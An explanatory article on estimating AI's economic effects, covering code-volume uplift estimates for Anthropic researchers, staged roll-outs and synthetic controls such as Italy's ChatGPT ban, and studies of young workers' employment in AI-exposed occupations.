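code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. "Other work" includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the middle of the answers he got when he asked around, and assumed that AI did not help with other work. Research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Each doubling of code multiplies research by about 1.41, because the other half of the job has not changed, and an eightfold increase is three doublings.

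The result depends heavily on β. The same formula gives 1.87 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, 2 if they spent one third, and 4.29 if they spent 70%. Kwa concludes the true figure is probably above 2, but he holds β at 0.5 throughout and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes that code can replace other work to a particular degree. Kwa relaxed this assumption with a more general function, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is low when the two must be used together, like left and right shoes, and high when one can replace the other.

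| σ | Speed-up in coding needed to explain 8× code | Share of time then spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The last column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without other work, sensible researchers will spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, and that speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The effects balance almost exactly because 8 happens to be close to *e*², about 7.39.

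This assumes that researchers write more code only when it is the best use of their time. If other work were a strict bottleneck, such researchers could never more than double their code, so Kwa treats the eightfold rise as evidence against a strict bottleneck. But a sceptic could assume the bottleneck exists and conclude that much of the extra code is worth very little. Anthropic does report one such bottleneck, in that its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

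### Discounting the code

Kwa gives three main reasons why eight times as much code might mean less than it seems. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, people may write code that is barely useful, and they may spend too much time coding because it has become fun.

METR's early-2025 trial provides some evidence of wordiness. The ten developers who completed tasks under both conditions added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (interval 1.22 to 2.57). The last two rows below use invented figures to show how the other two problems could add to this one.

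| Assumption, each added to those above | Useful code | Other work | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the code counts | 8× | 1× | 2.83× |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4× | 1× | 2.09× |
| Half of what remains achieves nothing | 2.2× | 1× | 1.48× |
| Coding takes 65% of working time, up from 50% | 2.2× | 0.7× | 1.24× |

The value in the last row falls because unnecessary code takes time from other work, which drops from 50% of the day to 35%. An analyst who knew only the number of lines of code could not tell any of these rows apart.

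Kwa doubts that the discounts are this large. Code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. In his experience, the newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones, so wordiness should explain little of the later rise. That argument does not rule out an increase in barely useful code, which people may write more of as coding gets easier. Kwa reports that his colleagues at METR produce plenty of it, including a tool for drawing the links between a project's tasks.

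AI may also speed up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, and adding the correction for wordiness lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The estimate depends heavily on β and on the value of the code, which nobody has assessed, so the calculation is better at showing what Anthropic would need to measure than at establishing that its researchers are more than twice as productive.

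### From one researcher to a company

Kwa's figure is for an individual researcher. A company would speed up by less, because its researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of a company's research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By this formula, if every researcher became 2.83 times as productive and computing power stayed the same, the company would speed up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

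For the company's pace to double, its researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. This helps to reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. The statement is harder to reconcile with the staff poll a month earlier. If the poll's median answer of 4 times applied to all research work, the formula would give a company-wide speedup of 2.1 times.

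Individual gains can also add up to more than the group's gain, because one person's extra output can take up other people's time. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may feel eight times as productive while her colleagues lose hours reviewing it. A survey in which people report only their own output will miss that loss unless the reviewers subtract it from theirs.

More computing power raises a company's pace even if AI helps nobody. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up research by a factor of 1.6. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. Because this figure describes the whole company, it can't be read as the uplift of its average researcher.

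## How do staged roll-outs and synthetic controls replace a missing control group?

AI rarely reaches everybody at the same time. A company may train some of its staff months before the rest, and a regulator may block a chatbot in one country while neighbouring countries keep it. Researchers who can't randomise access, and don't trust people's guesses about how they would have done without AI, can use people who lack access at the time as a control group. They then have to account for how the two groups already differed.

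### A roll-out with too few training places

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. An assistant built on a version of OpenAI's GPT suggested replies during chats, and 1,636 of the agents gained access to it, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session. Only two people taught these sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. People doing the same job, often on the same team, therefore got the assistant in different months or not at all.

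Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. That gap of 0.8 is misleading because the first group was resolving 2.0 an hour before getting the assistant. Comparing these agents with their own past reduces the gap to 0.5, but this still includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Agents without the assistant improved a lot through experience alone, from about 1.8 problems an hour when they joined to about 2.5 after eight to ten months.

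Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among people without AI from the change among people with it. If the agents who never got the assistant had improved from 1.7 to 1.9 over the same months (the 1.9 is invented), the estimate would be (2.5 − 2.0) − (1.9 − 1.7) = 0.3. Permanent differences between the groups cancel out, and so does anything that affects both equally, such as a busy tax season.

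Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a regression to make this comparison for every agent and month, adjusting for how long each agent had been in the job. They estimate that the assistant added 0.30 resolved problems an hour, or 15.2%. When they adjusted only for month and location, the estimate was 23.9%. Adjusting for who the agents were and how experienced they were therefore removes more than a third of the larger estimate.

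The method assumes parallel trends. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the code editor Cursor, explains this to mean that the two groups would have followed similar paths, on average, if neither had received the tool. The groups can start at different levels. Nobody can check the assumption for the months after the roll-out, because nobody can observe what the agents with AI would have done without it. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the roll-out, but groups that did so for a year can still diverge for an unrelated reason in the month AI arrives.

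At the software company, managers decided which agents got the assistant first. If they had picked agents who were about to improve anyway, that improvement would be wrongly attributed to the assistant. The AI supplier's staff said that managers mostly wanted to avoid sending a whole team to training at once, which has little to do with any agent's prospects. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues predicted each agent's access from the date the agent's team first got the tool, since a manager's opinion of one person should hardly affect that date. The estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.55. This gives no sign that favouritism inflated the original estimate, but the gap between the two makes the size of the effect, reported as 15.2%, less certain.

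The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents. The researchers could not find out who was in its control group, so they compared the 22 agents who had access to the AI with other colleagues, and found a similar gain. As in Ni and colleagues' randomised trial at Alibaba, the weakest agents benefited most, and service got slightly worse among the best. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before.

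The agents still waiting for access were about as free of AI as a control group is likely to be, because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. Spillover between agents is harder to rule out. Customers went to whichever agent was free, so faster agents may have left fewer customers for their colleagues. That would have lowered the colleagues' hourly totals and made the assistant look better than it was.

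### Later adopters as controls

Staged roll-outs can also mislead when the control is a worker who already has the assistant and is still improving. Suppose the assistant helps an agent solve 0.2 more problems an hour in the first month and 0.4 more from the second month on. A new user improves by 0.2 in her first month. A colleague who started a month earlier also improves by 0.2 that month, as his gain grows from 0.2 to 0.4. An analyst who uses him as her control will conclude that the assistant did nothing for her. Standard regressions can include such comparisons without the analyst noticing. Newer methods leave them out, and most of those that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried gave larger estimates of the effect.

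Studies of coding agents often use people who have not yet adopted the tool as a control group. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) compares developers who adopted Claude Code between April and September 2025 with 5,000 who adopted it over the following six months. Both groups eventually chose the tool, so they probably have similar tastes. The study drops 214 developers whose earlier code carried the signature of a rival agent, but code copied from a chatbot carries no signature. Some of the controls were presumably using AI in that way, so the baseline is closer to "without a coding agent" than to "without AI".

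*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) also matches each adopter with up to three projects that never adopted an agent and had been growing or shrinking similarly. Matching on past activity doesn't show why a project adopted when it did. If teams take up an agent just before a period of heavier work, their output would have risen anyway.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) uses the different dates on which news sites blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to estimate how blocking affects traffic. The estimate could be biased if publishers blocked crawlers because their traffic was already falling. Roughly 75% of the publishers blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, so only about a quarter remain as controls throughout.

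### Building a comparison out of several units

When AI affects a single country or website and no other closely resembles it, researchers can use synthetic control to build a comparison from a weighted mix of unaffected units, called donors. They choose weights so that the mix reproduces the affected unit's past, then apply the same weights to the donors' later values. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

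Take a website whose monthly posts, in thousands, were 100 and then 110 before AI arrived.

| | First period | Second period | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected site | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| Donor 1 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Donor 2 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Half of each donor | 100 | 110 | 120 |

Weights of one half reproduce the site's past exactly. The weighted mix then rises to 120 while the site falls to 105, so the estimated effect is 105 − 120 = −15.

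If AI had also reduced the first donor's posts by 10, that donor would have reached 110 without AI and the mix would have reached 125, so the true effect on the affected site would be −20. The error equals the donor's loss in posts multiplied by its weight in the mix. Here the error makes AI look less harmful than it was, but if AI had increased the donor's posts, it would make AI look more harmful.

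The restriction on the weights keeps the mix within the range of the donors, so no permitted mix of these two, which began at 80 and 120, could match a site that began at 150. Weights of −0.75 and 1.75 would match it (1.75 × 120 − 0.75 × 80 = 150), but the estimate would then depend on extending the donors' pattern well beyond anything observed. A guide from the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, lists both requirements: the event must not affect the donors, and the affected unit must lie within the range that mixes of donors can reach.

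A good fit to the past can also be luck. With 20 donors and only two past values to match, some mix of the donors will fit many histories unrelated to them. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that a larger pool of donors is not always better. Abadie, the economist who did most to develop the method, also cautions in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021) that applying it mechanically, without regard to context, can mislead.

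To judge whether a gap of −15 is unusual, researchers run a placebo test. They pretend that AI affected each donor in turn, build a mix for it from the others, and measure the gap. They usually divide each unit's gap after the date by its typical gap before it, so that a poor fit alone doesn't make a unit stand out. If AI had no effect and each of 20 units were equally likely to have the largest ratio, the affected unit would rank first with a chance of 1 in 20. The two donors in the example are too few for a useful test.

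### Italy without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians got it back in late April. Studies of the ban reverse the usual roles by using people in other countries, who kept ChatGPT, to show how Italians would have done with it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a new software version fell by about half for two working days, from a baseline of only about 2.4%. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

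The two researchers replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It finds no significant overall effect on output, but less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, which would mean that ChatGPT had been holding them back. *Beyond Code* (2025) instead reports that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Because the sign of the estimated effect depends on the sample and the measure of output, the ban is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT helps or hurts programmers' productivity.

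One problem is that Italians still had access to AI during the ChatGPT ban. GitHub Copilot and chatbots other than ChatGPT kept working, and anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, could still use ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a variant of synthetic control to build a comparison for Italy from other EU countries, and estimated that searches about VPNs jumped by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by roughly 10% over the week.

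If losing ChatGPT lowers a programmer's output by 10%, but 40% of users get round the ban without effort, the measured fall is only 6%. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat the estimates in their later paper as a lower bound. But getting round a ban can take time, and in their first paper they attributed the drop in releases mainly to this lost time. Evasion can therefore reduce the measured effect of losing AI while also adding a loss unrelated to how useful AI is.

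Easter could also have affected the results, since Good Friday fell six days after the ban began. The 2024 paper ends its analysis the day before Good Friday and finds no similar pattern in the week before Easter 2022. A few days of data also show only how programmers cope when a tool suddenly disappears, not how they would work if they had never had ChatGPT.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian company, so news about the company affected both groups. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the country's ChatGPT ban. A later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), reports that forecasts also became less accurate. The foreign analysts still had ChatGPT, but they may have used their Italian colleagues' forecasts too.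 If so, the ban hurt both groups, and the difference between them understates the harm.

### Did people stop asking each other for help?

Programmers used to post about 110,000 questions and answers a week on Stack Overflow. That fell to about 60,000 by 2022, and to about 40,000 six months after the launch of ChatGPT. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, aimed at countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor. Relative to these sites, and allowing for each site's own trend, posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16%, and by about 25% towards the end of the study period.

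None of the four comparison sites was entirely unaffected, since Russians and Chinese could use VPNs and some students surely asked ChatGPT about mathematics. If ChatGPT had cut posts on those sites by 5%, the true fall on Stack Overflow would be about 20% (0.844 × 0.95 = 0.80). A more serious weakness is that Stack Overflow is the only site treated as affected, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that happened to it that winter, including its own ban on AI-written answers. Questions alone fell by 12%, so the ban on answers probably doesn't explain the whole drop. With only five sites, a placebo test can't give a probability below one in five.

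Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, looked for the same effect on the discussion site Reddit. They compared 26 communities where people ask factual questions, such as about law or computer faults, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting, where most posts are photographs and projects. Hobbyists can ask a chatbot for advice, but it can't replace showing other people a finished jumper. Posts in the question communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, with an interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%.

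The researchers then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT did not exist and the true effect had to be zero. This placebo test, which uses dates in place of donors, showed that their most striking result reflected a decline that had been under way for years. Posts in "curiosity" communities, where people ask how things work or what an object is, fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's launch (p = 0.002), but the average fall at the earlier dates was almost exactly the same.

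Ibrahim and Zaki argue that similar drift could account for other published declines, such as an 8.3% fall in Reddit advice communities, which came from comparing the same communities with the year before. Their test is less damaging to the Stack Overflow study, which allowed for each site's own trend and concerned a different website. The test also casts some doubt on the precision of their own results, because the estimates for the question communities at the earlier placebo dates ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%. A 25% fall does look very unlikely, but the placebo estimates don't support their claim to rule out any decline above 3.4%.

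Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, posts in the question communities rose 24% relative to posts in the hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute this to ChatGPT, because Reddit signed a licensing deal with Google in February 2024, and Google began showing AI-written search summaries, called AI Overviews, to all American users that May. Both may have changed how many people Google sent to Reddit. For the same reason, Reddit is now a doubtful comparison for any other website that depends on search.

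### The same article in two languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the introduction of Google's AI Overviews to estimate how much traffic Wikipedia lost to them. Because Google did not show the summaries by default in Germany or France until 2025, the researchers compared nearly 500,000 English articles with their German versions.

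| Average monthly visits from search engines | Dec 2023–Apr 2024 | May–Dec 2024 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English article | 4,222 | 3,559 | 84.3% |
| German version | 624 | 557 | 89.2% |

Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives about 0.945, which is the 5.45% fall that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report. The comparison with French articles gives 4.82%. Dividing assumes that, without the summaries, both editions would have lost the same percentage of visits. If they would instead have lost the same number, the estimated fall is 663 − 68 = 595 visits per article, or about 14%. Using percentages makes more sense for articles that differ so much in popularity, but it is still a choice, and there are only five months of data from before May 2024 to check it against.

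Language is also a rough substitute for country. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the summaries affected only American readers, traffic from them would have fallen by 5.45 ÷ 0.4, or 13.6%. But Google had extended the summaries to more than 100 countries by early 2025, so some English readers elsewhere had them too. OpenAI also released its free model GPT-4o in the same week that the summaries launched in the United States. Germans and French people got GPT-4o too, so it distorts the comparison only if it drew a larger share of readers away from the English edition than from the others.

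### When every donor uses AI

In the first eight months of 2026, the mathematics section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, listed 47,127 papers, a third more than in the same months of 2025. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) built a synthetic control for mathematics from a weighted mix of 18 other sections, mainly in physics but also in computer science and economics. They chose the weights using data from January 2018 to December 2025, and the mix stayed within 2% of the real yearly totals from 2022 to 2025. It predicted 42,113 mathematics papers for the first eight months of 2026, and the actual count was 11.9% higher.

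The placebo test covered the fifteen sections whose mixes matched their pasts well enough. Mathematics had the largest ratio of these, which gives a probability of 1 in 15. When Nee and colleagues pretended that the break had come a year earlier, mathematics appeared to be 6.6% below its mix. An error that large in an ordinary year makes the 11.9% gap less remarkable, although the result held when any single donor was left out. arXiv also made it harder for new authors to post in late 2025 and January 2026, at the same time as the break. If that held back other fields more than mathematics, it accounts for part of the gap.

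The donor fields were also exposed to AI. Physicists and computer scientists use the same models as mathematicians, and the data used to choose the weights include three years in which ChatGPT was already available. If AI had raised the donors' combined output by 10%, the mix would have been about 38,300 papers without AI, and mathematics would be 23% above it. If AI had raised output equally in every field, the method would show no effect, however large the increase. Nee and colleagues therefore say they have identified an anomaly, not the share of papers due to AI. Extending the earlier trend in mathematics avoids the donors but gives an excess of 36.8% or 62.1%, depending on whether the trend starts in 2018 or 2020.

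Synthetic control still works for narrower questions. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studies a writing tool that a petition website released in some countries before others. Compared with petitions from a mix of countries still waiting for the tool, petitions in the first countries became longer and more varied in vocabulary, but they did not succeed more often. Some people in the waiting countries probably drafted their petitions with ChatGPT, so the study measures what the website's tool added, not how petitions would look if nobody had AI. Economists face the same limit when they compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI.

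## Can AI's effect be seen in jobs and national productivity?

Economists compare occupations rather than national labour markets, because every large economy now uses AI, leaving none without it for comparison. If AI is changing employment, the change should be largest in the jobs whose tasks AI can do.

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Eloundou and colleagues published a widely used set in 2024. They had people and GPT-4 go through the US government's list of tasks for each occupation and judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. In one version of the score, a task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, where four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score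 0, has an exposure of 0.6. Other scores use records of what people do with AI. Anthropic, for example, sorts conversations with Claude by task, and separates those in which people hand over the work from those in which they get help with it.

An occupation with a high score won't necessarily lose jobs. If AI halves the time a translator needs for each page, her employer might need half as many translators, or lower prices might bring in enough customers to keep them all busy. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) studied French firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI between 2017 and 2020, and found that employment grew in the occupations other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI.

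### The 19% gap

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of workers this age in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

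The baseline is therefore other young people's jobs, not a world without AI, and the researchers say they are not estimating a causal effect. The gap has widened, but by less than the headlines suggest, because the 13% reported in the first version of the study, in August 2025, came from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm. The gap at that time was already 15% on the simpler measure.

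Some details fit an AI explanation. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs did not leave at a higher rate. The declines were also larger in occupations where users mostly have Claude do the work for them, with no similar pattern in occupations where they mostly use it for help.

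The evidence on pay is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations. Both findings could be right, because base pay leaves out bonuses and overtime.

### The missing intercept

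A comparison of occupations fits a line such as

employment growth = *a* + *b* × exposure

The slope, *b*, measures how much better or worse exposed occupations did than others. The intercept, *a*, contains everything that affected all occupations equally, including any effect AI had on all of them. Comparing occupations cannot separate that effect from the rest of *a*. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

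The table below applies it to the ADP figures, on the assumption that young people's employment would have grown at the same rate in both groups without AI. It shows what AI's effect would have been for four possible values of that rate.

| Growth in both groups without AI | AI's effect on exposed jobs | AI's effect on less exposed jobs | AI's effect on all jobs held at 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | −26% | −8% | −18% |
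| +10% | −19% | 0% | −11% |
| 0% | −11% | +10% | −2% |
| −5% | −6% | +16% | +3% |

All four rows fit the payroll data equally well. The 19% equals AI's effect on exposed jobs only in the second row, where AI had no effect on less exposed jobs. In the last row, AI increased the total number of jobs for young people.

AI could raise employment in less exposed jobs because people move into them. Suppose more exposed and less exposed jobs each employ 100 young workers, and AI leads ten people who would have become programmers to become electricians instead. The more exposed jobs then employ 90 young workers, 18% fewer than the 110 in less exposed jobs, although the number of young people in work hasn't changed. Such moves can't fully explain the ADP data, because total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 2% while every older group grew. But that total does not show how many young people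 would have had jobs without AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

### Rival explanations for the gap

Even the gap between occupations may have causes other than AI. American interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed them for the fall in young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation had been to interest rates in the past. Young workers' employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, and the adjustment only reduced this gap to 17.8 points. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction,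 tend to have little exposure to AI. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office work. A better argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. From 2022, an American tax change stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, which made programmers more expensive to employ. If either were the main cause of the gap, excluding the technology industry should remove most of it. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

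Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, because many of the jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with. A 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work, their estimate fell only from 17.9 points to 15.2. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data, but nobody has shown which data are more reliable on this point.

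Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the most difference, cutting the estimate from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together leaves 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from a shortfall of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3. It is unclear whether adjusting for education is right. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared for work, the adjustment removes a distortion. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, it removes part of AI's effect. The data are too limited to settle this, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are few similar occupations to compare.

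Employment in exposed jobs had also been falling relative to other jobs since well before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed in the first months of the pandemic, then lost that gain by November 2022. It fell about 17 more points by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a pandemic boom should have returned relative employment in these occupations to its earlier level and no lower.

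That is a reasonable argument, but the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. It was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points over the next 43 months, or about 0.40 a month. If the decline would otherwise have stopped in November 2022, all 17 of the later points need explaining, but if it would have continued at the same pace, none of them do.

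The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, with an interval that included zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. A change in the survey's weighting explains some of the discrepancy. Another possible reason is that young people who would once have joined large firms now work for small ones.

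### Other countries and other baselines

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared workers who had adopted AI chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, instead of comparing occupations. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, all in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accountancy, journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated effects on earnings and hours that were close to zero, with confidence intervals that ruled out average effects above 2%.

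Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not reduce their young workforce any more than other workplaces did. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation of the American gap, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors.

The Danish comparison doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because it has a missing intercept of its own. If firms with and without AI cut back equally on junior staff because they expect AI to improve, the difference between them will be zero. The comparison is also contaminated, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even where the employer did nothing to promote them, and active support from employers almost doubled that share. If the effect on a workplace is proportional to the share of staff who use chatbots, the difference between workplaces with and without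 support is only about 40% of the effect of going from no users to all users. A 2% limit on the measured effect is therefore consistent with a full effect of up to about 5%. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and the American gap has grown since.

In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts are ending as well, and firms that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Because fewer contracts are also ending, this does not mean there are 75,000 fewer jobs. If a firm with 100 employees used to hire and lose 15 people a year, and now hires and loses 10, it still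 has 100 employees, but people looking for a first job have a third fewer openings. As in America, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that people can often do the office jobs in which junior hiring fell from home.

The exposure comparison can mislead, as Canadian data show. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study that compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI might replace people. Subtracting the first change from the second gives −0.2 − (−0.7) = +0.5 percentage points, which, taken at face value, would suggest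 that AI had helped young people get hired.

More probably, something else hurt the less exposed jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, mentions American tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth. In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) find that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as analysts or programmers, so their difficulties would mainly appear as lower hiring in less exposed jobs. The main American comparison excludes teenagers because it starts at age 22.

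Other Canadian data look more like the American results. The Bank of Canada finds that since 2019, unemployed people have found it increasingly hard to get work in highly exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. The rates at which people leave or lose their jobs have stayed about the same in both groups.

| Study | Who is compared with whom | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed jobs | Employment 19% lower in exposed jobs by June 2026 |
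| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Chatbot adopters and non-adopters in exposed jobs | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours by December 2024 |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Young hires in more and less exposed jobs; firms with and without intensive AI use | Larger fall in hires in exposed jobs; similar total employment across firms |
| Statistics Canada, as described by CityNews | Hiring in 2022 and 2026, by exposure | Larger fall in youth hiring in less exposed jobs |

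These results are compatible, because AI could be reducing openings for young graduates in some office jobs without much affecting total employment or the pay of people who already have jobs. But the Danish and Canadian results are a reason for caution about attributing the whole American gap to AI.

### Estimating productivity from tasks

Productivity is how much an economy produces for each hour of work. A country has only one productivity figure, so there are no less exposed units to compare it with. Economists can instead estimate AI's effect on each task and add up the results:

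productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Making a task cheaper raises national productivity in proportion to that task's share of the economy's total costs. If bookkeeping accounts for 10% of costs, firms use AI for half of it, and AI makes that half 20% cheaper, the gain is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. The economy can then produce as much as before with 1% fewer resources and use what it saves for something else.

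The best-known estimate of this kind is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that about 20% of American work is exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saved 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of total costs, since labour is only part of a task's cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

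The formula's result depends almost entirely on its inputs. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision, a different technology, and his estimate of cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, before coding agents existed. The table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
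| Acemoglu (2024) | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Twice as many tasks | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| Twice the saving as well | 9.2% | 28.8% | 2.6% | 0.26 |
| All exposed tasks, twice the saving | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% | 0.56 |

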